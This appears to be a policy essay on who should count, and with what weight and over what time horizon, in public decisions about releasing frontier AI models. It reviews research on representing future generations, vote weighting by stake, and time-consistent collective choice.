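The 60 group decisions are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they were not independent. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and there were only 12 chains. The students may also have done what they thought their professors wanted. They could see members of the "future" in the waiting room, but people making decisions about AI can't see the future generations they affect. The representative also made up a third of the group, a far larger share than a single guardian would have in a parliament.

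The role of imaginary future resident is part of Future Design, a programme the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo conceived in 2012 (Nakagawa, 2024, *Praxis of Future Design*). The method has since been used outside the laboratory. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes the first attempt to use it in a Japanese municipality. A citizens' assembly on frontier AI could easily borrow the method, for instance by asking a third of its members to argue as residents of 2060.

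Those members might not imagine everyone who will be alive in 2060. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (Imada, Inoue and colleagues) reports two studies with the same kind of game, in which people chose the sustainable option more often when they believed future members of their own group would benefit. Americans speaking for the future might therefore speak mainly for future Americans, although a frontier model would affect people everywhere.

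### Whether anyone can represent people who do not exist

Critics can object that a voting rule needs preferences, and that people who don't exist yet have none to represent. Supporters reply that representatives often act on people's interests instead, as parents and courts do for babies, and that a guardian for future generations can safely assume they will have basic interests such as health and freedom.

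This reply works better when a release offers a small convenience now and a real chance of permanent harm, because almost any account of basic interests would count against it. It works less well for deciding how much risk to accept for faster cures, which no such account settles. Basic interests therefore better support letting a guardian slow down irreversible decisions and demand reasons for them than giving it the deciding vote on every release.

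Another difficulty is that today's decisions affect who will be born. Suppose a government delays a powerful model by five years. People take different jobs, some couples never meet, and others conceive at different times. After a century, the populations with and without the delay might have nobody in common. Now suppose the government doesn't delay, and people in 2126 have lives worth living but are worse off than the people who would have existed after a delay. None of them can say that the decision harmed them, because they would never have existed if the government had delayed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and its best-known statement is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

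Parfit responded by comparing outcomes rather than looking for a victim. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is the worse one. This principle covers many cases but leaves open those in which the numbers differ. Extinction is the extreme case, and judging it requires deciding whether it is bad that people who would have had good lives never exist. Other philosophers hold that everyone has a claim to certain minimum conditions, whoever they turn out to be. On that view, a person born into a dictatorship that cannot be overthrown has a complaint even if they would never have existed without the policy that produced it.

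The problem seems less serious for a guardian than for a theory of harm. A school governor can look after the interests of pupils who will enrol in 20 years without knowing who they will be, even if the school's reputation affects which families move to the area. The guardian would likewise act for whoever came to exist. Children already alive do not raise the problem, and many will live to see 2100.

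It is harder to dismiss the practical worry that a guardian will mistake its own opinions for the interests of the unborn. One member of the Knesset complained that Israel's commission had gone beyond providing facts and a range of positions to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". On frontier AI, an enthusiast could claim that future people need the cures as soon as possible, or a sceptic that they need protection from a catastrophe, and future people could not contradict either of them.

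In Israel, a committee of three legislators and three academics had to recommend at least two candidates for commissioner for future generations, none of whom could have been active in politics in the previous two years. The commissioner's opinions had to be detailed and include comparative research. These rules could keep out party politicians, but every opinion on what future people need still involves a moral judgement. A futures assembly would at least spread that judgement among many people. The law could also require a guardian to publish the best case against its advice, so that legislators could see which parts rested on evidence and which on the guardian's values.

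### AI systems as a voice for the unborn

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) suggest in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* that generative AI could act as a proxy for those whom present decision-makers do not hear, including future people and the natural environment, though this would require thoughtful design and responsible deployment. An AI system could comment on every proposal, even one with a 90-minute deadline, and could examine secret evidence on a developer's own computers.

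A model's answers about what future generations would want are hard to check. *The Economist* could show that models' values often differ from people's by comparing models' answers with those of living people, but nobody can survey the people of 2060. Researchers could test the method on the past by training a model only on text written before 1990, asking it what people in the 2020s would want, and comparing its answers with real surveys. Success would be encouraging, but values might change in different ways over the next few decades.

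AI may be one cause of that change. A model might correctly predict that people in 2060 will be glad its developer released it early, but they might be glad only because they grew up with that developer's products. Their approval would then be a poor reason for the release.

A developer should not provide the only AI system that represents future people in a decision about its own model, because it could adjust the system's instructions until it gave the advice the developer wanted. An independent guardian could put the same questions to models from several developers, publish the instructions and let members of an assembly challenge the answers. If the models disagreed, the guardian would still have to choose between their answers, and legislators who resented Shoham's moral judgements would have as much reason to resent that choice.

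## Whose preferences count, and with what weight

A public vote needs a list of voters, and a citizens' assembly needs a population to draw its members from. A company that consults the public has to choose whom to ask, and a guardian for future generations has influence only if someone has already agreed that unborn people count. All four therefore require someone to decide whose preferences count before anyone states a preference.

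### Baum's three choices

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the decision about whose preferences count, and how, into three parts: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum responds to proposals that AI systems should learn their ethics from society. In one of these, coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent system would work out what people would want if they could think as well as it does. Such proposals appeal to designers who don't want to impose their own values on everyone else.

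Baum replies that designers can't leave the three choices to the AI system, because they have to specify whose views it should learn before it can learn any. The system could later recommend using a different group's views, but that recommendation would depend on the group it started with. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

How preferences are measured can change the result even when it is settled whose preferences count. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her views on how she ought to drive would save energy. Similarly, someone who subscribes to every new model might tell a pollster that companies release models too quickly. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies in which people's discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to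 infinity, apparently in large part because researchers measured them differently.

When preferences are combined, one group can dominate the result. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from anyone who wrote to it, so a few persistent users taught it obscenities that most people did not want. If AI systems' preferences ever counted, someone could copy one system until the copies outvoted every human. Future generations raise a similar problem because they may vastly outnumber the living. A company that writes its model's values without consulting anyone still has to decide whether future people count. Baum thinks such choices can matter more than whether the company uses social choice.

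### Four answers on standing and weight

The most familiar answer is to give equal votes to the citizens of the state that makes the decision. The political theorist Robert Goodin makes the best case for it in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024). People who live near each other tend to deal with each other often and in varied ways, so it makes sense for them to agree on common rules. Goodin thinks this justified national electorates when distant people had little effect on one another, as in Japan before Commodore Perry arrived, but no longer does. States still have electoral rolls and courts, which no global electorate has. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* adds that giving a say to everyone affected significantly weakens self-determination.

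National votes work worst when a decision benefits the country voting but harms people abroad. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) takes an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Even a well-governed United States might approve this if Americans gained overall, even if storms grew worse elsewhere. American voters could likewise approve an AI model that criminals would use mainly against countries with weak computer security. The foreign nationals whom the US government barred from two Anthropic models in June 2026 had no vote in choosing that government.

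The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In 2007 Goodin argued for giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In practice the test has to be possible effects, because nobody knows who will actually be affected until one option has won. A narrower principle would include only people bound by the law in question. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) think this principle works best as one part of the all-affected principle. In the 2024 chapter, Goodin proposes a higher tier of government for matters that cross borders, in which everyone affected would have one vote.

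The best argument for giving everyone affected an equal vote is that nobody has to live with a decision in which they had no say. The worst case is that a large majority with little at stake imposes a heavy loss on a few people. Goodin argues that equal votes are defensible because people's stakes roughly balance out when a government decides many different things, but he concedes that this may fail for a single-purpose body such as a water board. An assembly that dealt only with frontier AI would also be a single-purpose body, so his defence would not cover it.

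Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, would give people influence in proportion to their stake, meaning how much the choice affects their interests. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough. They argue that when stakes plainly differ, equal votes disrespect people with a great deal to lose by putting them at the mercy of people who are barely affected. Weighted votes break the anonymity axiom, but they point out that democracies already give outsiders a weight of zero.

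*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates the appeal of weighting votes by stake with an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each person supports a different proposal, which matters immensely to them, and opposes the other two, which matter very little to them. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses on the question they care about most. If votes are weighted by each person's stake in the proposal, all three pass.

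Weighting votes by stake works worst if it gives wealthier people more votes. An investor who could make a billion dollars from a release seems to have an enormous stake. Angell and Huseby reply that a sum of money is a poor measure of how much it matters to a person's life, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. This is a reasonable answer, but someone would have to compare an investor's profit with a clerk's job, and the investor could probably hire better lawyers to argue their case.

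The fourth answer is to protect some rights from any vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see rights as an extreme case of their principle, since if only one person has a stake in a matter, such as what to believe, only that person should decide it. That reasoning doesn't cover a model release, which affects many people. A better argument is that even when preferences are counted fairly, small gains to many people can outweigh a terrible harm to a few. Rights work worst when two of them conflict. A patient who will die while a release is delayed and a stranger whom the model endangers could both appeal to a right to life, and calling both rights absolute doesn't help anyone choose between them.

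### One release, counted in different ways

Suppose 100 people are affected by a choice between releasing a model now and delaying it for a year. The table shows each person's benefit and expected harm from releasing it now, in the same units.

| Group | Benefit each | Harm each | Net stake each | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 developers | 5 | 1 | 4, for release | 10 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
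| 60 users | 2 | 1 | 1, for release | 60 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| 30 non-users | 1 | 6 | 5, for delay | 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 |

The non-users bear 180 of the 250 units of harm. Release wins 70 to 30 if everyone's vote counts equally, but delay wins 150 to 100 if votes are weighted by stake. If only citizens of the developers' country could vote, and these were the 10 developers, 25 of the users and 5 of the non-users, release would win 35 to 5. A right not to bear more than 4 units of expected harm would block the release regardless of the vote.

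The weighted vote picks the option that is better in total. Here it goes against release, which would bring the developers and users a net gain of 100 but the non-users a net loss of 150. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that the vote always picks the option with the better total if people vote according to their interests and the weights are recalculated for each pair of options. Choosing by total also avoids the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting, because each option has a single total and the options can be ranked by it.

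Their theorem can also give priority to people who are badly off if the stakes are calculated from a function of each person's wellbeing that rises more slowly as wellbeing increases, such as the square root. A fall from 9 to 4 then counts as much as a fall from 100 to 81, since the square root drops by one in both cases. Angell and Huseby object that this method would give a slightly disadvantaged person who is barely affected more weight than a well-off person whose plans depend on the result. This objection seems to misread the theorem, which gives anyone who is barely affected a weight close to zero.

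A regulator that has filled in such a table hardly needs a vote, though. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that people often know roughly how much someone has at stake without knowing which option that person would prefer. A cancer patient, for example, clearly has a lot at stake in the pace of AI, but might want faster progress to speed up research or slower progress for fear of a less reliable medical system.

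The result also depends heavily on the estimates. If the harm to each non-user is 4 instead of 6, each non-user's net stake falls to 3 and release wins 100 to 90. If the developers persuade the regulator that their own net stake is 10 instead of 4, release wins 160 to 150. Goodin warns that asking people to state their own stakes would invite this kind of exaggeration. The problem is worse for frontier AI because the developer often also has the best evidence about the harm.

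Rights would still matter under a weighted vote. Suppose the harm fell on just three people, with a net loss of 20 each. Release would win by 100 to 60, and only a right or some other limit could protect them.

### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

The arithmetic used to combine preferences can also introduce weights unnoticed. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, showed people dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used answers from 1.3 million people. Its method estimates how much importance each person gives to features of the possible victims, such as their age, and averages these estimates across the population.

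*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined this average mathematically. It assumed a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same preferences. An arrow can represent each group's preferences, with its direction showing how the group trades one feature off against another. The average is a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. If the possible choices are spread evenly in all directions, the share of choices on which two arrows correspond to different decisions is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

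Suppose the minority is 30 per cent of the population and the arrows are at right angles, so that the groups disagree about half of all choices. The average lies about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 23/90, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes. If the angle is 150 degrees, the groups disagree about 83 per cent of choices and the minority wins only about 13 per cent of the disputes. The more the groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins falls below 30 per cent.

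People who understand the averaging method can make this worse by misreporting their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can shift its own report in the opposite direction until the average matches the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 30 per cent, a stable pair exists as long as the groups disagree about less than roughly 86 per cent of choices.

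When people are setting a single risk threshold, taking the median limits the effect of exaggerated answers. But if developers take the median of each feature separately, a 30 per cent minority loses every dispute with the majority, even when everyone is honest. Following one person chosen at random would give the minority its full 30 per cent weight on average, but would leave a serious decision to chance.

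Real populations are less neatly divided than in this model. Still, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found a similar imbalance in Moral Machine data. It compared a single model trained on everyone's combined answers with five rules meant to give groups a proportional share of decisions. Under the proportional rules, satisfaction was more evenly spread and higher among the least satisfied people. The comparison used cases chosen for high disagreement, where the choice of method matters most.

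### People affected by a model's outputs

To study weights, Wojtowicz and colleagues (August 2026) measure how much better or worse off a model's outputs leave each person, compared with choosing between two answers at random. Under their assumptions, ordinary training on human feedback has the same average effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and giving the answer that labeller would choose. Whoever recruits the labellers therefore sets the weights, and people who label nothing have no weight, however much the model affects them.

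Researchers tested several methods on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Some people were worse off than with random answers under ordinary feedback training, when the model maximised total welfare, and when it imitated a random choice of person. The researchers then set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. This protected the people who had done worst but lowered average welfare, which fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

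Mathematically, a floor has the same effect as extra weight for whoever would otherwise fall below it, so rights and weights are more alike than they seem. If non-users have a net stake of 3 in the release example, release wins by 100 to 90. A rule against imposing a net loss of more than 2 on anyone would block release, and so would weighting the non-users' stakes a little over 11 per cent more.

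The results depend on a simplified model in which preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features. All 2,387 people had compared answers, so the data cannot show how an AI model affects someone who never took part, such as the owner of a server that an AI agent breaks into.

### Who sets the weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method concentrates power in whoever sets the weights and floors, and they don't say who should set them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base stakes on a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that someone would have to choose the theory before the people affected could vote on it.

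A vote on the weights cannot settle them by itself, because someone must first decide who votes. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) makes this point about referendums on who should have a say, and mentions a vote in Stockholm from which many people thought suburban commuters had been wrongly left out. Letting the commuters vote on their own inclusion would have assumed that they should have a say.

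The release example has the same problem. Suppose the 100 people first vote on whether to weight votes by stake, and everyone considers only the coming release. If votes in this first round count equally, the 70 who want release defeat weighting by 70 to 30. Weighting wins by 150 to 100 if the first round is itself weighted by stake. Either rule would win a vote held under that rule, so the first vote can't settle which one to use.

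Choosing whose preferences count raises the question of who gets to choose, and then of who chooses them. A charter could end this regress in practice, but not in logic, because somebody still has to adopt the charter. The charter would be fairer if people agreed on it before they knew which decisions it would cover. A user who gains from this year's release might lose from next year's, and so has some reason to protect whoever bears the risk. This works less well for people who expect to be on the same side of every decision, such as a developer's large shareholders.

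Early choices can also last a long time. Baum notes that each American state has had two senators, whatever its population, since a compromise in 1787. Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who won the vote in the nineteenth century were reluctant to share it, although in other cases voters did eventually extend the vote, as they did to women. A charter for frontier AI should therefore expire unless a broader group, including people the first version left out, renews it. Someone other than the developers should estimate the stakes and publish the figures.

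Children and future generations would need someone else to use their share of influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give it to trustees, and they favour the electorate as a whole as the trustee for future generations. They think that designing institutions on the assumption that living people don't care about their successors is insulting and possibly self-fulfilling. On this view, a separate guardian for future generations would need a stronger justification, such as evidence that voters neglect later generations when a decision is irreversible.

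### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Better estimates of who bears which risks would help most. If the main danger is a catastrophe that would kill almost everyone, stakes are roughly equal, so weighting votes by stakes would change little, and leaving out foreigners would be very hard to defend. If the main dangers are job losses or attacks on poorly protected computers, stakes differ greatly and equal votes look worse. Much of the disagreement about weights may therefore be disagreement about what frontier AI is likely to do.

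Researchers could also survey the people affected by past release decisions and count the answers under several sets of weights. If the same option nearly always won, a developer or regulator could use equal votes without measuring stakes. If the winner often changed, researchers could use the counts to see which estimates most needed scrutiny. They could also ask people to choose a weighting rule before telling them whether they were developers, users or non-users. Agreement at that stage would be a good reason to write the rule into a charter, though people might still reject the rule after losing under it.

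## Consistent plans when people value the future differently

A group can agree on whose preferences count and how much, and still be unable to keep to its own plans. Suppose two people have equal weight, but one has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. A developer will finish a model in a year. Releasing it then would give each person a benefit of 10. Releasing it a year later, after more safety work, would give each person a benefit of 14 at that later date.

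| | Release in year one | Pause, then release in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient person, judging today | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Patient person, judging today | 9.00 | 11.34 |
| Average today | 7.00 | 7.42 |
| Impatient person, judging in year one | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| Patient person, judging in year one | 10.00 | 12.60 |
| Average in year one | 10.00 | 9.80 |

Today the pair multiply benefits one year away by 0.70, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, and benefits two years away by 0.53, the average of 0.25 and 0.81. They value pausing at 7.42 and releasing the model at 7.00, so they promise to pause. When year one comes, they value releasing at 10 and pausing at 9.80, so they break the promise and release the model.

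Nobody has learned anything new, and the impatient person has always wanted the release while the patient one has always wanted the pause. But now that the release is imminent, the impatient person's preference has doubled in strength, from 1.5 to 3, while the patient person's has grown only from 2.34 to 2.60. Outsiders would probably attribute the broken promise to bad faith or commercial pressure.

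A plan is time-consistent if the people who made it still prefer it when the time comes to carry it out. Each of these two people makes time-consistent plans alone, but the plans they make together are not time-consistent.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem, which they published in a journal in 2015, concerns a group whose members all live with the same sequence of outcomes, one in each period. Each member has a constant discount factor and values a sequence by adding up its discounted benefits. The group gives every sequence a single score, which changes smoothly as the outcomes change. Jackson and Yariv ask the score to meet two conditions:

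- If everyone prefers one sequence to another, so does the group. This is the Pareto principle.
- The group's ranking of two sequences stays the same if both start a period later, after an identical first outcome. It also ignores any periods in which the two sequences are the same. This is their version of time consistency.

If every member has a different discount factor, the only scores that meet both conditions copy one member's preferences. Jackson and Yariv call such a score dictatorial. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that this is a milder kind of dictatorship than Arrow's, because the dictator can change when members' preferences change. For example, a rule that always followed the member with the median discount factor would count as dictatorial here.

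The proof starts from a result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that a score of this kind must use one constant discount factor. The pair in the example might try 0.7. They could then face a change that adds 48 to this year's benefit, takes 140 from next year's and adds 100 to the year after. The change is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 to the impatient person and 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 to the patient person. With a factor of 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the group would reject it even though both members want it.

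Similar changes rule out every other factor between 0.5 and 0.9. In each case, the impatient person gains mainly from the first year and the patient person mainly from the last, while the loss falls in the middle. A factor outside that range would make the group more patient, or less patient, than everyone in it. The group's factor must therefore be either 0.5 or 0.9, and a similar argument shows that the group must also share the view of how good each outcome is held by the member whose factor it uses.

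Averaging the two people's valuations avoids this mistake, since 48 − 98 + 53 = 3. But the averaged discount factors are 0.70 for one year and 0.53 for two, so the group's discount rate is not constant. Its factor from year one to year two is about 0.76, and for later years it climbs towards 0.9. The group is therefore more patient about distant choices than immediate ones, which Jackson and Yariv call present bias.

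Many plans would still hold. In the example, the pair break their promise only if the benefit of waiting is between about 13.2 and 14.3. If the benefit is larger, they wait as promised, and if it is smaller, they never promise to wait. If they made the promise ten years ahead, the range would widen to between about 11.1 and 14.3. Pauses planned further ahead are therefore easier to promise and more likely to be abandoned.

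The theorem applies whenever people differ at all in patience, and real differences are large. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries made up 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience, so even an assembly drawn from one country would have the problem.

Voting does not remove the problem. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority votes over all possible sequences produce cycles unless a majority share the same discount factor. Pakhnin avoids this by letting people vote only on the plans that individual members think best. The plan of the person with median patience then wins. If a third person with a discount factor of 0.8 joined the pair, the group would keep its promise, because 0.8 × 14 is 11.2. But this rule excludes any plan that no member thinks best, such as one with more benefits early and late and fewer in between, even though the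 patient and impatient members might both prefer it to the winning plan.

### Letting the weights change with the date

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too strict. They distinguish three properties. Time consistency means only that people still prefer today's plan tomorrow. Time invariance means that the group evaluates the future in the same way on every date. Stationarity means that, on any one date, delaying two options by the same number of years does not change which is better. Any two of these properties imply the third.

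A group that gives weight to people with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must give up invariance or consistency. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance. Millner and Heal show that a group can stick to its plans if its weights depend on the date. For each year that passes, it multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the equal weights become 0.25 and 0.45, or about 0.36 and 0.64 after rescaling. In year one, the later benefit of 14 is worth about 10.6, which is more than 10, so the pause goes ahead.

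The changing weights disadvantage people who care most about the near future. By year five the patient person has about 95 per cent of the weight, and by year ten about 99.7 per cent. A new voter who was impatient for cures would join a system that gave such views almost no weight, although they had half the weight at the start. The changing weights in effect follow what the original group would have wanted, so they favour earlier decision-makers over later ones when the two conflict.

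Millner and Heal defend changing the weights over time for a fixed group of people, using the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers and Bertha saves. If a planner gave them equal weight again ten years later, he would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would think unfair. Alcalá (2018) shows in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* that the same changing weights can arise when people with different discount factors share consumption efficiently.

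A pause does not compensate the impatient person as the inheritance did. Ada lost her later claim because she had already enjoyed the money. In the release example, everyone has the same release date, so the impatient person loses influence without getting anything early. A developer or regulator could offer something in return, such as earlier access to a weaker model, but the weights alone do not provide this compensation.

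Millner and Heal think time invariance is the more realistic assumption for successive generations. They imagine a country with enough oil for many generations, where the people alive at any time decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably apply its own views, because earlier and later ones have no vote. Millner and Heal consider this likely, but do not claim that it is right. Their weights would suit a six-week delay, with nearly the same people present throughout, much better than a ban meant to last 50 years.

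Another solution is to count later generations from the start. Pakhnin reports that Feng and Ke do this by weakening the Pareto principle so that it applies only when everyone in every generation agrees. For example, both people want the change of 48, −140 and 100 this year. But if next year's decision-makers have the same two discount factors, they lose 90 and 50 from it, so a planner who counts them has a reason to refuse. Feng and Ke prove that, if people differ only in patience, a planner can give everyone some weight and still plan consistently by using any constant discount factor above that of the least patient person. However, the planner may overrule everybody alive, which a guardian for future generations would find hard to defend in an elected parliament.

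### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), 60 people acted as planners for groups of three. Tokens of different colours stood for different periods, so nobody had to wait. Each member's discount factor determined how much money a colour was worth to them. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. More than a third of the planners preferred 105 tokens immediately to 160 a period later, but preferred the 160 when both options were moved back by a period. Across all such choices, three quarters of the planners showed present bias and only one planner was consistent. About a third acted as though they wanted the largest total payment, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

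Millner and Heal object that the planners made separate choices on a single occasion, rather than making a plan and later reconsidering it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against stationarity, but it provides little evidence about whether planners stick to their plans.

Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, used real delays to test whether groups choose consistently over time. Sixty people in Rennes, in groups of five, met three times at four-week intervals and chose between smaller payments soon and 500 euros later. Before each decision, members saw one another's answers in four straw polls. They then voted, and the median answer applied to everyone. The groups' decisions showed no significant inconsistency. When the researchers instead averaged the members' private answers, as a planner might, the result was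 inconsistent on one of two measures.

This is encouraging for group decisions, but the groups avoided the problem mainly by becoming very patient. About 83 per cent of groups usually held out for the full amount, compared with 30 per cent of individuals. People who do not discount the future have no differences in patience to reconcile. In 54 per cent of cases the group's decision was more patient than the member's own choice, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues suspect a bandwagon effect. Straw polls might help an assembly keep to a pause of a few weeks. However, there were only 12 groups, and waiting eight weeks for money is much easier than waiting years for a medical treatment.

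### Commitments that fade

AI agents that serve several people face the same difficulty. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates it with the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day a person either plays, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, playing today and working every day after is worth 3.20, and playing for two days before starting work is worth 3.18. So the person plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the figures are the same the next day, so the person plays again and ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.00, the least of the four options. A developer that always preferred one more release before a pause would end up in the same position.

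Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such preferences can meet four conditions:

- The combined preferences follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty.
- What the group wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and every person's preferences make some difference.

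An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the first and third conditions require the group's utility to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with the same weights in every situation. For the group to be consistent, each person's weight multiplied by their own discount factor must equal that weight multiplied by the group's discount factor. This is possible only if everyone has the same discount factor.

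The conditions become compatible if the weights can depend on what has already happened. Pitis reaches essentially the same rule as Millner and Heal, which is to multiply each weight by its discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work is then worth 2.70 and playing for one more day 2.68, so the plan holds. An AI agent would need to remember only one extra number for each person or goal.

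But Pitis doesn't think that later generations should carry out their ancestors' wishes for ever, and suggests two compromises. One is to commit for a fixed number of steps and then reset the weights. This gives the first decision-makers most of what they want, because they care little about the distant future. In the Peril, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth more to them than working every day, whatever happens afterwards.

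The other compromise is historical discounting, in which old commitments fade gradually. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of the inherited weights and those that present decision-makers would choose. The share given to the inherited weights is η, a number between 0 and 1. Pitis tested this on a version of the Peril in which, over ten steps, people come to want one day of play in ten.

| Share of inherited weights (η) | Resulting plan | Value to the first decision-maker |
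|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

When η is 0.9, the first decision-maker keeps 97 per cent of the best possible value, and later ones still get the pattern they prefer. The pause needs even less commitment. In year one, the inherited weights are 0.36 and 0.64, while fresh weights would be equal. The pair keep their promise as long as the inherited weights make up more than a quarter of the mixture.

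These small, invented cases do not show how large η should be for decisions about frontier AI. A high value protects long safety projects from brief changes in opinion, but a low value suits a field in which people's wishes may change for good reasons within a year or two. Whoever chooses η decides how much power people today have over later decisions, though a later majority could reset η. Replacing only a few members of the decision-making body at a time might make this harder.

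### Equal treatment of endless generations

A society could avoid disagreements about patience by not discounting the future at all. The pause would then win by 14 to 10 on every date, and no generation would count for less because it came later. But if the future has no end, another impossibility result applies. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003) that no numerical score for infinite futures can both stay the same when two generations swap levels of wellbeing and rise whenever one generation gains and none loses (the Pareto principle).

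The proof constructs a pair of futures for each number between 0 and 1, the second slightly better than the first. Each pair leaves a gap between two scores, and the two conditions prevent these gaps from overlapping. Every gap must contain at least one fraction, so each number would need a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

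The result matters little for decisions about frontier AI. For any finite number of generations, simply adding up their wellbeing meets both conditions. The sum also stays finite if humanity has a small, constant chance of dying out each year and planners weight each year by the chance that people will still be alive. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, all future years together count for about as much as 1,000 certain ones. This discounts future years only for uncertainty, which John and MacAskill also accept in their posterity impact statements. Differences in patience are a more pressing problem for a regulator because they can disrupt even a three-year plan.

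## Fair shares of influence over many decisions, as preferences change

Even people who are equally patient can disagree about speed in every decision. Suppose a regulator faces ten similar decisions about whether a company may release a new model now or only after more tests. Of the 100 people affected, 60 always favour faster release and 40 always favour caution. Under majority rule, the 60 win all ten. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, point out that a split of 51 to 49 would produce the same result, and that majority rule maximises the total number of individual wins (here, 60 × 10 = 600).

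Another method is to choose the split that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's number of wins. If the 60 win k of the 10 decisions, the product is k^60 × (10 − k)^40. This is the twentieth power of k³ × (10 − k)², so the same split maximises both.

| Won by the 60 | Won by the 40 | k³ × (10 − k)² | Total individual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 | 3,087 | 540 |
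| 6 | 4 | 3,456 | 520 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 500 |

Majority rule scores zero because 40 people have no wins. The best split is 6 to 4, which matches the sizes of the two groups. Giving the 60 people a seventh win would raise each of their totals by a sixth but cut the total of each of the other 40 by a quarter, and the product would fall. Maximising the wins of the worst-off people would instead give 5 to 5, however many people were on each side.

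### Weights that grow for people who keep losing

A regulator can rarely plan ten decisions together, because it doesn't know what the later ones will be. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposed rules that use the record of past decisions but need no information about future ones. Each time, people mark the options they approve of, and each person's vote has a weight. One of the rules, Perpetual Consensus, works like this:

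1. Everyone starts with a weight of 1.
2. The option whose supporters have the most weight in total wins. People whose weight is zero or less do not count.
3. Everyone's weight then rises by 1.
4. The winning supporters who counted share a cost equal to the number of voters, here 100.

When the 60 win, each of them pays 100/60, or about 1.67. When the 40 win, each pays 2.5.

| Decision | Weight of each of the 60 | Weight of each of the 40 | Total weights | Winner |
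|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 to 40 | Speed |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 20 to 80 | Caution |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 80 to 20 | Speed |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 40 to 60 | Caution |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0 | 100 to 0 | Speed |

After the fifth decision everyone's weight is 1 again and the pattern repeats, so the ten decisions split 6 to 4. Nobody has to identify the two camps beforehand, and the rule still works if people form new alliances on each question.

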